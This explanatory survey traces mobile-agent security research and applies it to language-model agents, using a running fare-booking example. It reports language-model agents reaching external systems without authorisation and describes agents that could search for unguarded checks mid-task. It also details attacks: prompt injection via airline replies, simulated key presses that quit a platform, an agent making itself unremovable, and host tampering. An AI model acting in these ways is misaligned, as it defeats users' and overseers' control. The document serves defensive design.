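A proof can be hard to find, but the platform can check it mechanically without knowing or trusting the producer. If someone changes the loop in transit to run up to 150, the platform derives a different statement and the old proof fails. An altered program can pass the check only if it still satisfies the platform's safety rules.

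When Jansen and Karygiannis reviewed proof-carrying code, it could enforce memory safety and showed promise for limiting resource use. They listed several obstacles: no standard way to write the safety rules, too little automation for producing proofs, proofs that could become very large, and dependence on the platform's hardware and operating system.

### Three platforms under attack

By 2001 several products had implemented the interpreter approach. In *Evaluating the Security Of Three Java-Based Mobile Agent Systems* (2001), Fischmeister, Vigna and Kemmerer tried to break three of them: a beta version of Aglets 1.1, the commercial product Jumping Beans 1.1, and Grasshopper 1.2.2.3, the reference implementation of an industry standard for mobile agents. They installed the systems on a test network of Solaris, Linux and Windows NT machines. All three systems kept lists of what each agent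 could access and enforced them through their own versions of Java's security manager.

For each system, Fischmeister and colleagues drew up a matrix showing which components, such as the agent, the policy and the window system, could reach which others. They then tried the possible operations and compared the results with the policy. They tested only authorisation, not how the systems identified agents or limited their resource use.

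| System | What a visiting agent could do | Why it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Aglets | Rewrite the platform's security policy | The security manager did not check changes to the policy database |
| Aglets | Show a fake login window and collect the password | The setting that should have forced a warning label had no effect |
| Jumping Beans | Shut down the whole system | The security manager did not cover Java's exit command |
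| Jumping Beans | Move on and leave behind a full-screen window that nobody could close | Windows ran separately and no longer belonged to the agent |
| Jumping Beans | Make itself impossible to remove | An agent could give up every permission on itself, including the administrator's |
| Grasshopper | Shut down the system through a standard Java window component | The platform trusted the component and did not check calls made through it |
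| Grasshopper | Quit the system with simulated key presses | The platform did not guard the queue of keyboard and window events |
| Grasshopper | Read and change system settings | The platform did not check access to them |
| Grasshopper | Replace the security policy | Any newly created policy automatically became the valid one |

In the policy attack on Aglets, the agent had to find its own way to the platform's policy, because the platform never gave it a reference. The agent first caused an error on purpose. Java's error report lists the classes whose code was running at the time, including some of the platform's. The agent examined those classes with Java's own facilities for inspecting code, found the names of others and examined them in turn. It was looking for static methods, which a program can call without holding a reference to any object. One of them led to the policy database,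 where the agent could add or alter any rule.

Four years earlier, the Aglets designers had specified a reference monitor and a protected core, but the tested version failed the requirement that no agent can alter the monitor. Grasshopper failed the requirement that every access pass through the monitor, because Java's security manager has a separate check for each kind of access and Grasshopper's developers had left some out. Jumping Beans has a sound rule that an agent's permissions may shrink but never grow, but one agent became unremovable because the developers had made no exception for the administrator. Recovery required deleting the platform's saved state by hand and restarting it, since otherwise the agent came back after a reboot.

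Fischmeister and colleagues reported mainly the attacks that succeeded, and on Aglets only those that were new, so their study does not show how common such holes were. It does show that writing a platform in a safe language does not make the platform safe. Java's memory checks held throughout, and the agents used ordinary calls that the developers had forgotten to guard.

### Scripts and local servers

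An MCP server that the user installs on a personal computer is visiting code, like a skill's script, and both often run with all the user's rights. To convert currencies, the fare-comparison skill from the previous section needs only the amount, a table of exchange rates and a place to put the answer, so a platform can run its script in a sandbox that offers nothing else. Reads matter more here than they did to Wahbe and colleagues because a laptop holds passwords and private documents, so a sandbox that stops only writes would not address the main risk.

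Telescript's permits can also be applied to language-model agents with little change. A platform can cap the time, memory and money that a skill's script or an entire agent may use. These agents often start other agents to share the work, and Telescript's rule that offspring draw on their parent's allowance would prevent a parent with a €500 budget from giving each of them €500. White's 10% reserve is also useful because an agent that learns its budget is nearly used up can cancel a half-finished booking. If the platform kills the agent without warning, the traveller may be left with a reserved seat and no record of it.

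Some tools that developers give agents undo these protections. Agents that write software commonly have a tool that runs any command the model produces, which is close to the first operation Jansen and Karygiannis would have denied. A policy on individual tools does little to limit such an agent, because this one permitted tool can do almost anything, so the sandbox where the commands run has to set the limits.

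Proof-carrying code could in principle cover a script but not a skill's written instructions, because step 3 requires the platform to derive from the code exactly what it will do, which is not possible for a paragraph of text.

### Permitted actions in the wrong service

Isolation protects much less against prompt injection. When airline C's reply leads the buying agent to choose the €400 seat, every action the agent takes is permitted. Removing its payment tool would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from buying any seat.

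On the Grasshopper platform, a visiting agent sent the key combination that quits the system, watched for the window asking the user to confirm, and then sent the key press that confirmed. The person at the keyboard was allowed to quit the system, and the platform could not tell the agent's key presses from that person's. A language-model application that asks for approval before a payment must ensure that the answer comes from a human, through a channel the agent cannot write to.

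Since the payment is permitted, the platform has to find out where the decision to pay came from. Designs from 2025 onwards do this by placing the monitor around the model, on the assumption that outside text may have taken the model over.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best known of these designs, CaMeL, which uses two language models and an interpreter. CaMeL would handle the fare errand as follows.

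1. The traveller's request goes to a privileged model, which knows what tools exist but never sees what they return. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python: ask airlines A, B and C for fares, take the lowest, and pay if it is no more than €500.
2. The interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When an airline answers in free text, the program passes the answer to a quarantined model. That model has no tools and must reply in a fixed form, here a number of euros. Airline C's sentence urging the agent to book at once goes no further, because a number has no room for it.
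4. The interpreter attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities. A value calculated from others inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the records on the arguments with a policy written in code. A policy for payments might require that the payee's account number come from the traveller's own address book. If the check fails, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the traveller.

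Steps 1 to 3 prevent outside text from adding, removing or reordering the agent's actions, because the program exists before any outside text arrives. They do not protect the values that fill in the program, which steps 4 and 5 are meant to do. Without them, if the errand involved finding the airline's account number in an email, a forged email could supply the attacker's account, and the agent would follow its plan and pay the wrong party.

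Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. A typical task used a little under three times as much text with CaMeL, and model providers usually charge by the amount of text. These drawbacks seem acceptable for payments and private data, though perhaps not for every web search.

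The success rates in the previous section depended on the attacker's skill. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on either model resisting injection, but it does depend on the interpreter having no vulnerabilities and on someone having written the right policies. It also leaves several risks. Airline C can still quote €370 and add charges later, because the interpreter accepts a false price as a valid number. A quarantined model that summarises hotel reviews can still return a summary manipulated by the reviewers. Someone who watches which outside requests the program makes, or how many, can sometimes infer private information from them. And if the interpreter asks for approval too often, people start approving without reading.

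CaMeL also struggles when the next step depends on text the privileged model is not allowed to see. For example, that model cannot write a program for "Do what the airline's email asks" before anyone has read the email. Such a request lets the email's author choose the action, so no monitor can both allow it and keep outsiders from directing the agent.

### Other designs with a monitor outside the model

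Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft tried to recover some of that flexibility in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). In their system, Fides, the model still chooses its next action after each result, as in an ordinary agent. The surrounding software labels every piece of data by how trustworthy its source is and how confidential the data is. It stores untrusted results outside the model's context and shows the model only a name for each, which the model can pass to other tools. The model can still read the contents, but its context then takes on their lower level of trust, and policy can block consequential actions.

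In 1997, Karjoth and colleagues planned a rule for Aglets that would have allowed network access only to agents that had not read files. As in Fides, an agent's permissions would have depended on what it had already taken in. Fides can be more selective because it tracks pieces of data, whereas the Aglets rule would have checked only whether an agent had accessed the file system.

Progent, the tool-call checker that did well in the adaptive tests described earlier, is simpler than CaMeL because it does not trace where a call's arguments came from. That makes it easier to add to an existing agent, but a rule that allows payments to airlines of up to €500 would let through the unwanted €400 seat. CaMeL stops that attack because the program from step 1 already specifies the lowest fare.

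All these monitors depend on knowing what each tool does. In the 2001 tests, a visiting agent that could not shut down Grasshopper directly did so through a standard window component that the developers had trusted. Security researchers call a component whose authority is misused in this way a confused deputy. Similarly, an MCP server that offers a "fare search" may also write files or contact other services, and a monitor that checks only the call's name and arguments will not detect this. A platform therefore needs to sandbox the server as well as monitor the model.

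### Harm without a hostile author

The older research covered errant agents as well as malicious ones. White wanted permits to contain both, and Jansen and Karygiannis noted that a programming error could exhaust a platform's resources as thoroughly as an attack. Still, the defences that decided how much to trust an agent relied mainly on who was responsible for it. A typical Aglets rule gave more privileges to agents from a known manufacturer or owner, on the assumption that danger came from strangers.

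In 2026, AI developers reported that their own agents had reached external systems without authorisation. Neither of the old categories, malice and programming error, fits this well. The developers made and operated the agents and had no hostile purpose. A programming error is usually an instruction somebody wrote wrongly, but nobody writes out a language-model agent's actions in advance. A platform that graded agents by author would have put these agents among the most trusted.

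The newer designs partly share this weakness. CaMeL keeps outsiders from changing the privileged model's program, but it assumes the program fairly represents the user's request. If that model chose an unauthorised route to a legitimate goal, steps 1 to 3 would not help, because no outside text would be involved. The policy check in step 5 and a sandbox would still apply, because both limit an action regardless of who initiated it. For a developer's own agents, these are the protections that matter, and they have to cover the agents' tests and training as well as the finished product.

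The 2001 study by Fischmeister and colleagues also suggests how hard it is to guard every call. The researchers searched for and found the unguarded calls, and their visiting agents then carried out attacks that people had planned. A capable language-model agent that meets an obstacle can do some of the searching itself in the middle of a task, so a missing check may matter even if no human attacker has noticed it. White pointed out that agents usually work unattended on servers, where misbehaviour is harder to see than on the user's own computer. Many language-model agents run this way today.

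Operators also need to be able to stop an agent no matter how it has changed its own settings. In Jumping Beans, the region's controller could not remove an agent that had given up all rights over itself, because the removal command depended on the agent's own list of permissions. A stop control for a language-model agent should be in software that the agent has no tool to change, and should also stop any agents that the agent has started.

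## Detecting a host that tampers with an agent

The defences in the previous section rely on the platform's control over everything a visiting agent does, but a dishonest platform can use that control against the agent. A malicious host can skip a comparison in the buying agent's code, change a number in its state, or run it on a modified Java virtual machine that returns wrong results. The agent can't check for this by itself because the host also runs the checking code. Jansen and Karygiannis found that methods for protecting agents therefore mostly aim to deter tampering by detecting it, while methods for protecting platforms aim to prevent attacks.

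Some systems reduced the danger by restricting agents' travel. Jumping Beans returned each agent to a secure central host between stops, so only the last host visited could have caused any new damage. An Aglets platform could refuse agents from platforms it did not list as trusted, and an owner could limit an agent's itinerary to trusted hosts. These restrictions don't suit free-roaming agents, which choose their next stop based on what they have learned so far. Researchers designed most of the methods below for such agents.

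### Sealing results with keys that the agent erases

Bennet Yee's partial result authentication codes help detect tampering with the quotes an agent has already collected. They use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag calculated from some data and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce the correct tag for changed data. Gunupudi and Tate (2004) describe the method in *Performance Evaluation of Data Integrity Mechanisms for Mobile Agents*. In the fare errand, it works as follows.

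1. The traveller's computer picks a random key *k*₁, keeps a copy and gives the key to the agent.
2. At airline A, the agent calculates a tag for the €420 quote with *k*₁ and stores the tag beside the quote.
3. The agent calculates the next key as a hash of the current one, *k*₂ = h(*k*₁), erases *k*₁ and moves to airline B.
4. At B, it seals the €380 quote with *k*₂, calculates *k*₃ = h(*k*₂), erases *k*₂ and moves to C.
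5. When the agent returns, the traveller's computer derives all the keys from *k*₁ and recalculates the tags.

Airline C receives only *k*₃. To change B's quote from €380 to €480 undetected, it would need to make a new tag with *k*₂, and it can't run the hash function backwards to get that key. This gives the scheme forward integrity, meaning that a malicious host cannot change earlier hosts' results without the owner noticing.

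Step 3 is the weak point because the host runs the instruction that erases the key. Suppose airline A keeps *k*₁ instead of erasing it, and the agent returns to A for a second round of bids. A can calculate *k*₂ and *k*₃, raise B's quote to €450 and C's to €430, and reseal both. Every tag passes the traveller's check, and A wins with its €420. A could also give the key to a partner further along the route. Gunupudi and Tate add that the method does not guard against hosts that add or remove results.

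Yee also considered having a trusted third party timestamp a fingerprint of each result. The agent would then have to wait at each platform until the next time period began, which would limit how fast it could travel.

### A chain that names the next host

Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998), in *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, made the hosts do the sealing. In the version with digital signatures, each host signs with its own private key, so the agent carries no secret that a host could copy. Suen (2003), in *Mobile Agent Protection with Data Encapsulation and Execution Tracing*, gives the formula for the entry that host *P*ᵢ adds:

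*O*ᵢ = Sigᵢ( Enc₀(*o*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ), *H*ᵢ ), where *H*ᵢ = h(*O*ᵢ₋₁, *P*ᵢ₊₁)

Here *o*ᵢ is the host's offer and *r*ᵢ is a random number it picks. Enc₀ encrypts both with the traveller's public key, so no rival can read the offer. The random number prevents a rival from encrypting every plausible fare and looking for a match. *H*ᵢ is a hash of the previous entry and the name of the next host, and Sigᵢ is the host's signature over the encrypted pair and *H*ᵢ. The traveller starts the chain with a dummy offer, whose hash is *H*₀ = h(*r*₀, *P*₁).

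Airline B's entry therefore contains its encrypted €380, a hash of A's entry combined with C's name, and B's signature. If C edits the entry, the signature no longer matches. If C deletes it, C's entry directly follows A's, but A calculated its hash with B's name, so the traveller sees that an entry is missing. B can't lower its offer later either, because C's hash covers B's original entry.

That last property is inconvenient in an auction, Gunupudi and Tate point out, because a host that wants to change its bid has to add a new one while the agent keeps carrying the old one, so the agent grows with every round. They describe an alternative from Loureiro, Molva and Panetrat in which one integrity value covers the whole set of offers, and a host can use its secret key to replace its own offer. However, each host has to agree on a key with the traveller's computer, so that computer must stay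 online if the agent picks its hosts along the way. Gunupudi and Tate removed this requirement by letting each host create its own key and encrypt it for the traveller. In their tests, this ran about as fast as the original and made the agent somewhat smaller. Two cooperating hosts could still replace all the offers collected between their visits.

### Cutting entries out

The 1998 chain has the same weakness. If A and C cooperate, A can sign a new entry that names C instead of B as the next host, and C can put it in the chain and drop B's entry. The traveller then receives two valid offers, €420 and €400, and books with C. B's €380 offer is gone, and the chain contains no sign that the agent visited B. A single host that the agent visits twice can also remove everything collected between the visits. Researchers call this attack truncation. It works because the traveller doesn't know where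 a free-roaming agent went, and a list of planned stops would expose it.

Zhou, Onieva and Lopez (2004), in *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack*, describe a series of repairs. Cheng and Wei required each host to have its entry countersigned by the host before it. The first host, A, then can't issue a replacement entry, because the traveller's computer would have to countersign it and does so only once. But this repair failed if the agent went from one host to another and straight back. The host it returned to had countersigned the other host's entry, so it could forge a replacement.

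In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, each entry covers signatures from the two preceding hosts, and a host rejects an agent if those two hosts are the same. The scheme withstands two colluding hosts, and they say an extension could handle more. The scheme reveals each host's identity to the next two hosts, and every host has to contact its predecessor before the agent can leave.

Other attacks need no accomplice. Roth (2002), in *Programming satan's agents*, found flaws in protocols by three research groups, including Karjoth's, and in some that relied on secure hardware, and proposed ways to strengthen them. Suen describes an attack on the 1998 chain in which an honest host signs whatever the attacker needs. In the fare errand, airline C could carry it out as follows.

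1. C sets the traveller's agent aside and copies its opening entry, which names A as the first stop.
2. C sends A an agent of its own that carries this entry. It asks for a fully flexible ticket instead of the cheapest one, and names C as its next stop.
3. A answers honestly with €490 and signs an entry that names C as the next host.
4. C puts this entry into the traveller's agent in place of the real entries from A and B, adds its own €400 and sends the agent home.

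Every signature is valid, and A has done nothing wrong. The attack works because A's signature covers the fare but not the question or the agent that asked it. Jansen and Karygiannis warned about this problem, writing that a host's signature should cover enough context, such as the time and the query. *Security in the Sanctuary System* (Hohlfeld, Ojha and Yee, 2002) observes that cryptographic protection against malicious servers fails without a secure way to identify agents. It names an agent by the part that never changes, including its code and the settings its owner gave it. Different agents then have different names, so C could not pass off A's answer to C's agent as an answer to the traveller's agent.

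Hohlfeld and colleagues also state that, in general, if the servers provide only authenticated connections, an owner can be sure only of the stops before the first malicious server and after the last one.

### Re-running the agent

A chain protects quotes against later hosts, but it doesn't show that any host ran the agent correctly. If the agent keeps a running note of the cheapest fare, host C can overwrite that note while running the agent. *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 1998) addresses this by making each host keep a log that lets the owner re-run the agent.

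The log can leave out results the owner can recalculate. If a statement uses only values the agent already has, the host records just the statement's number. If a statement takes in something from outside, the host also records the value it received. Vigna called the first kind white statements and the second kind black statements. At airline C, the agent's log could look like this:

| Statement | Type | Log entry |
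|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the airline for its fare | Black | 1, €400 |
| 2. If the fare is lower than the best so far, make it the best | White | 2 |
| 3. Go home | White | 3 |

As Suen describes the protocol, a trusted third party collects signed receipts. Each host confirms which code and state it received. When the agent leaves, the host sends a hash of the new state, a hash of its log and the name of the next host. It keeps the full log. If the traveller later suspects tampering, the traveller's computer requests the hosts' logs, checks them against the hashes and re-runs the agent from the beginning.

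Suppose C changed the best fare from €380 to €400 and named itself as the seller. In the re-run, statement 1 receives €400 from the log, and statement 2 leaves the best fare at €380. The resulting state doesn't match the hash that C signed, so the traveller can show that C cheated. But if C quotes €370 at statement 1 and adds charges later, the re-run matches, because tracing checks what a host did with its inputs, not whether the inputs were true.

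Suen lists several other drawbacks. Nobody can check the agent's integrity if the third party fails. Checking also takes a lot of computation, because the owner has to re-run the whole journey in order. An owner who often suspects tampering might as well run the agent at home.

Later designs changed who does the checking and what the log contains. Tan and Moreau (2002), in *Certificates for Mobile Code Security*, had a verification server do the re-run and issue a certificate. Hohl (1999), in *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States*, modified Vigna's protocol to compare the agent's state with one from an honest host. *Interaction tracing for mobile agent security*, a thesis from the University of Southampton, treats the agent as a black box and records only its inputs and outputs.

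### Several copies and a vote

Another approach is to send copies of an agent to several hosts and accept the majority's answer. Suppose three copies look up an exchange rate on three unrelated machines, and each machine has a 10% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least two are dishonest is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, and they would still have to give the same false answer to win the vote. This assumes that the machines fail independently. If one company owns two of them, the chance is at least 10%.

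Voting doesn't help with the fares themselves, because only airline C can say what C charges, and three copies of the agent would all get that answer from the same host. Sending a separate agent to each airline does help, since no airline then handles another's quote. The present-day version of the errand already does this by sending each airline its own request.

### Checking the state on arrival

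The methods so far look for evidence of tampering in records, while state appraisal, developed by Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, looks for it in the agent's state. Jansen and Karygiannis explain that the agent's author and its owner each write an appraisal function, which is code that tests the state. Both sign the agent, so a host can't alter the functions unnoticed. Each platform that receives the agent runs the functions and uses the results, along with its own policy, to decide what the agent may do.

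The functions check invariants, which are conditions that should always hold. For the buying agent, two invariants could be that the ceiling is €500 and that the best fare equals the lowest quote on the list. If an invariant fails, the agent gets no privileges. The functions can also check conditions that only limit what the agent may do. For example, an agent with fewer than three quotes could be allowed to request more quotes but not to pay.

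If C overwrites the best fare with €400 but leaves B's €380 on the list, the second invariant fails. If C also changes B's quote to €480, the state is consistent and the agent passes. The developers conceded that normal results may not always be distinguishable from deceptive ones. Jansen and Karygiannis added that an agent can have very many possible states, and that subtle attacks are much harder to foresee than obvious ones. State appraisal is therefore most useful when a wrong state looks different from any right one.

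### Who the host is now

A language-model agent usually depends on several companies, each running part of it. The table lists what each could alter in the buying agent.

| Company | What it runs | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model | Use a cheaper model, add instructions to the context, or replace the model's answer |
| API reseller | A connection between the agent's program and the provider | The same, and the provider might not know |
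| Cloud operator | The surrounding program | Change fares, the spending limit or tool calls |
| Memory store | Notes from earlier sessions | Edit notes, delete them, or return an old version |

The older methods fit a language-model agent's memory store best. Yee's agent had to carry its key onto each host, but the program that runs a language-model agent often stays on one machine, so it can keep the key there and add an authentication tag to each note before sending it to the store. If the store edits a note, the tag no longer matches. The store can still truncate the record by deleting the newest notes or returning an older copy. To detect that, the program can link the notes in a hash chain and keep the latest hash itself. This protection fails if the same company runs both the store and the program, since it then holds the key.

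A reseller is harder to check, because the customer sees only the text that comes back. The provider could sign each response together with a hash of the request, and the customer could verify the signature. This would show that the reseller had changed neither the question nor the answer, just as a signature over the query would have stopped C from misusing A's quote, but it would not show whether the provider itself was honest.

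### Checking that the right model ran

A provider that charges for a large model but runs a small one is claiming work it did not do. Researchers faced the same problem in metacomputing, which pools many computers for one large task. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* presents an audit mechanism for Java programs that has a high probability of catching a host that claims work it did not do.

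A language model calculates a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Vigna's tracing, the scoring would be white because it depends only on the weights and the context, while tool results and the random choices would be black. A provider could log the black values, and a verifier with the same weights could re-run the model and compare hashes to check for tampering.

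The comparison would often fail even if the provider were honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Processors split the long sums inside a model among many units, and the split can vary with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. The model's token scores therefore differ slightly from run to run. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text then builds on that token. Comparing hashes shows only whether two results are identical, not how much they differ.

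A verifier can check a provider's output without generating any text, by feeding that output into its own copy of the model and checking each token's score. Rounding shifts these scores only slightly, so an honest provider's tokens stay close to those that the logged random numbers would have produced. A different model will eventually choose tokens to which the advertised model gives a low probability. This takes less time than a full re-run because a model can score a finished text faster than it can write one.

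The verifier must then decide how much difference to accept. With a tight tolerance it will accuse honest providers, but with a loose one it may miss a provider that stores the weights at lower precision to save money, because the scores of such a copy can be very close to the original's. A loose tolerance also lets a provider steer the agent. If the model assigns almost equal probability to "book airline B" and "book airline C", the provider can choose C without going outside the accepted range. Vigna's check would have caught any such change to a white statement.

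Anyone with suitable hardware can check a service that runs an open-weight model, but the weights of a closed model are normally available only to its developer and the developer's partners, so an outside auditor would have to act as Vigna's trusted third party. Customers without such an auditor can send the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to one they trust, and compare the range of answers. This can reveal a substitute model, but it cannot verify a particular answer. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and use the right model for those.

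Random audits work well against a provider that cheats often. Suppose it uses a cheaper model for 5% of a customer's 5,000 calls, and an auditor checks each call with a probability of 2%. If each check detects the cheaper model 90% of the time, the auditor has about a 99% chance of catching the provider at least once. But if the provider tampers only with the call that decides which airline to book, the chance of catching it is 2% × 90%, or 1.8%. Important calls therefore need to be checked every time, which is practical if there are few of them.

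Encrypted computation and trusted hardware could in principle give stronger guarantees, and they are also ways to hide an agent's secrets from its host.

### What a signature leaves open

Several groups are now applying signed chains to the records of language-model agents. *Applying Cryptographic Attestation to Agentic Applications* (Sajid, 2026) describes a Diagrid product that signs every step of a workflow and verifies the chain each time the program loads its state. The article comes from the vendor, but the method is sound against someone who edits the log afterwards. However, if the host that runs the workflow also holds the signing key, it can sign a false step as easily as a true one. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has published an unfinished draft called *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026) on how to prove that an exact action was authorised,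 and by whom.

Neither kind of record shows why an agent acted. Suppose airline C falsely tells the buying agent that B charges €40 for cabin bags, and the agent books with C. A complete chain would show that C sent this message, that it arrived before the booking, and that the agent's program made the booking, but not whether the message changed the decision. In Vigna's log, the traveller could see that statement 2 compared two fares and which was lower. A language model has no such statement, because the whole context goes into every choice.

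An investigator could run the model many times with and without C's sentence, since the output varies between runs. If the model chose C in 80 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 10 of 100 without it, the sentence clearly mattered. But if a review site had repeated the claim about bags, removing C's sentence alone might change nothing, even though either text would have been enough to lead the model to choose C. The model's own explanation doesn't settle the question either, because the same process generates it.

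An investigator can answer part of this by using CaMeL's records to trace a payment back to the quote that determined it. The investigator cannot trace a value through a model, because the records show only which texts the model read.

When a context grows too long, many agents have the model replace the older part with a summary. Airline B's signature covers only its original message, so if the summary gives B's fare as €480, the chain can prove only that the agent's program wrote the summary. The program should therefore keep the signed originals outside the context and check them before it pays.

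### When the state is prose

State appraisal requires someone to predict what a corrupted state looks like, which is feasible for the parts of a language-model agent that have a fixed form. If a session moves from the traveller's laptop to a cloud service and back, the laptop can check that the system prompt still matches its signature, that the ceiling is still €500, and that every stored fare matches a signed reply from an airline. It can also check that the log contains no payment the traveller didn't approve.

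The rest of the state is ordinary language, for which invariants are much harder to write. Because B's flight leaves at 6 a.m., a cloud operator could favour airline C by adding a line saying that the traveller dislikes early departures. The line contains no command or suspicious address, and plenty of travellers would say the same. The developers' concession about deceptive results applies to almost any sentence like this. An appraiser would have to know what the traveller actually prefers to detect the change.

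A second language model could read the transcript and look for anything odd. It would probably catch clumsy changes, such as an order to ignore the spending limit. But attackers who adapted to text filters like this one beat most of them in the tests described earlier. The second model could also raise false alarms, because people sometimes change their minds mid-task.

A program can avoid part of the problem by keeping anything that controls money or access out of prose. The ceiling, the approved sellers and the traveller's firm requirements can be separate fields that the traveller signs and ordinary code checks. The program can also use appraisal as Farmer, Guttman and Swarup intended, to decide how much an agent may do. After a session returns from a machine the traveller doesn't control, the agent could still compare fares, but it would need the traveller's approval to book one.

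## Hiding an agent's secrets from its host

The checks in the previous section test for changes, so they don't detect a host that only reads an agent. If the buying agent carried the traveller's card number to airline A, the airline could copy the number, run the agent correctly and pass every check.

Yee (1997) wrote in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* that with standard approaches agents "have no hopes of keeping cryptographic keys secret", because a malicious server can see an agent's complete internal state. To sign a purchase order, the agent needs its private key in memory in usable form, and the host controls the memory. Encrypting the key doesn't help, because the agent then has to carry a second key to unlock it, and the host can read that one too. For this reason, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle concluded in a 2003 survey, *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions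 on Untrusted Hosts?*, that payments would require both protecting an agent's data and having the host run the agent without being able to follow what it was doing.

### Calculating with encrypted functions

*On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, 1978) suggested that some encryption functions might let a computer work on data without decrypting it. In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin applied the idea to mobile agents to keep an agent's function secret from its host. In their scheme, the host evaluates the encrypted function on its own data and gets a result that only the agent's owner can read.

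Suppose the traveller scores flights with a secret formula, f(x) = 3x + 5, where x is the journey time in hours. Airline A's journey takes 7 hours. Paillier's cipher, published a year after Sander and Tschudin's paper, makes the example simple. Multiplying two numbers encrypted with it gives an encryption of their sum, so raising an encrypted number to the power 7 gives an encryption of 7 times that number.

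1. The traveller encrypts the two coefficients and sends E(3) and E(5).
2. The airline calculates E(3)⁷ · E(5) = E(21) · E(5) = E(26).
3. The airline returns the result, and the traveller decrypts it to 26.

For example, suppose the public key is *n* = 35, and every result is the remainder after division by *n*² = 1225. To encrypt *m*, the traveller picks a random number *r* and calculates 36^*m* · *r*³⁵. With *r* = 2, E(3) is 683, and with *r* = 3, E(5) is 257. The airline calculates 683⁷ · 257 and gets 314. The traveller knows that 35 = 5 × 7, so they can work out the decryption exponent, 12, the smallest number divisible by both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. They calculate 314¹² and get 1121, then subtract 1 and divide by 35 to get 32. They multiply this by 3 to get 96, because 3 × 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. Dividing 96 by 35 leaves a remainder of 26, which is the decrypted result.

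Anyone can factor 35, so real keys have more than 600 digits. The random *r* prevents guessing, as the random number did in the signed chain of offers.

The airline can also handle higher powers of *x*, because it knows *x*. When *x* is 7, a term 2x² becomes E(2)⁴⁹. But the airline cannot multiply two encrypted numbers or tell which is larger. Sander and Tschudin's method covered polynomials and similar functions, so it offered no practical way to keep the lower of two fares. Hohl (2000) noted in *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States* that there were plans to lift this restriction, but that nobody had implemented the method, so its efficiency was unknown.

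In *Extending Tamper-Proof Hardware Security to Untrusted Execution Environments*, Loureiro, Bussard and Roudier instead encrypted Boolean circuits, which can represent any function with inputs and outputs of fixed length. Their method mixes the circuit's outputs using secret matrices and adds a fixed number of deliberate errors, which only the owner can remove. To help detect tampering, the owner rejects any result that does not contain exactly that number of errors. With a code that turns 524 bits into 1,024, they put the chance that a made-up result passes at no more than 2⁻²¹⁵. The host can still tell when two inputs lead to the same output, and a single circuit for a whole program would be unrealistically large.

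An agent can also use an encrypted function to sign a purchase. But if the agent carried a hidden signing function, the host could use it to sign anything. Sander and Tschudin therefore proposed "undetachable" signatures, which combine the signing function with the function that produces the message. Claessens and colleagues describe a later version that uses RSA, a widely used signature method. In the fare errand, it would work as follows.

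1. The traveller hashes a name and the purchase conditions (Lisbon to Oslo, at most €500) into a number *h*, and signs it with the private key *d* to get *k* = *h*^*d*.
2. The agent carries *h* and *k*, but not *d*.
3. Airline B hashes its own name, the traveller's name and its €380 bid into a number *x*, and calculates *h*^*x* and *k*^*x*.
4. Because *k*^*x* = (*h*^*x*)^*d*, the second number is a valid signature on the first.

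The airline could do the same with a €900 bid, but the signature would still be tied to the €500 ceiling, and anyone who checked it could reject the purchase. The airline can't sign an unrelated message. However, the method does not ensure that the agent chooses the lowest fare, so Airline C can attach its €400 bid and get a valid signature even though B's fare is lower.

### When the host learns the answer

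In Sander and Tschudin's scheme, only the owner can read the result. Algesheimer, Cachin and colleagues argued in *Cryptographic security for mobile code* (2001) that this limits the approach. A host that learns any output can run the agent again with other inputs. For example, an agent that tells an airline whether it accepts a fare would quickly reveal its secret price ceiling. The airline could try €500, then €750, then €625, halving the range each time, and find any whole-euro ceiling below €1,000 in about ten runs. No encryption of the code prevents this, because the airline is only using the agent as intended.

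"Cryptographic Security for Mobile Code" argues that a host can learn an agent's output safely only if the agent's owner places minimal trust in a third party. It proposes an independent "secure computation service" that helps the host run the agent but learns nothing about the calculation. The agent carries a scrambled circuit and, for each bit of the host's input, two encrypted keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The host sends the service the encrypted keys that match its input, and the service decrypts only those, so the host can evaluate the circuit for that input only. One service could support many applications, and the paper describes the protocol as practical for small functions.

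Splitting an agent's secret avoids the need for a single trusted party. *Protecting Co-operating Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (Endsuleit and Mie, 2002) divides an agent's data among several agents on different hosts. The agents compute together, and none of them holds the whole secret. More than two thirds of the hosts must be honest at any one time, so a group of seven agents can tolerate two dishonest hosts. The agents also have to replace their shares regularly, since an attacker could otherwise collect enough shares to reconstruct the secret as the agents travel.

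### What encrypted calculation costs a language model

In 2009 Craig Gentry published the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers and therefore any calculation on them. With a language model, the roles are usually reversed, because the provider holds the model and the traveller's context is the secret. The provider would run its model on the encrypted context and return an encrypted answer.

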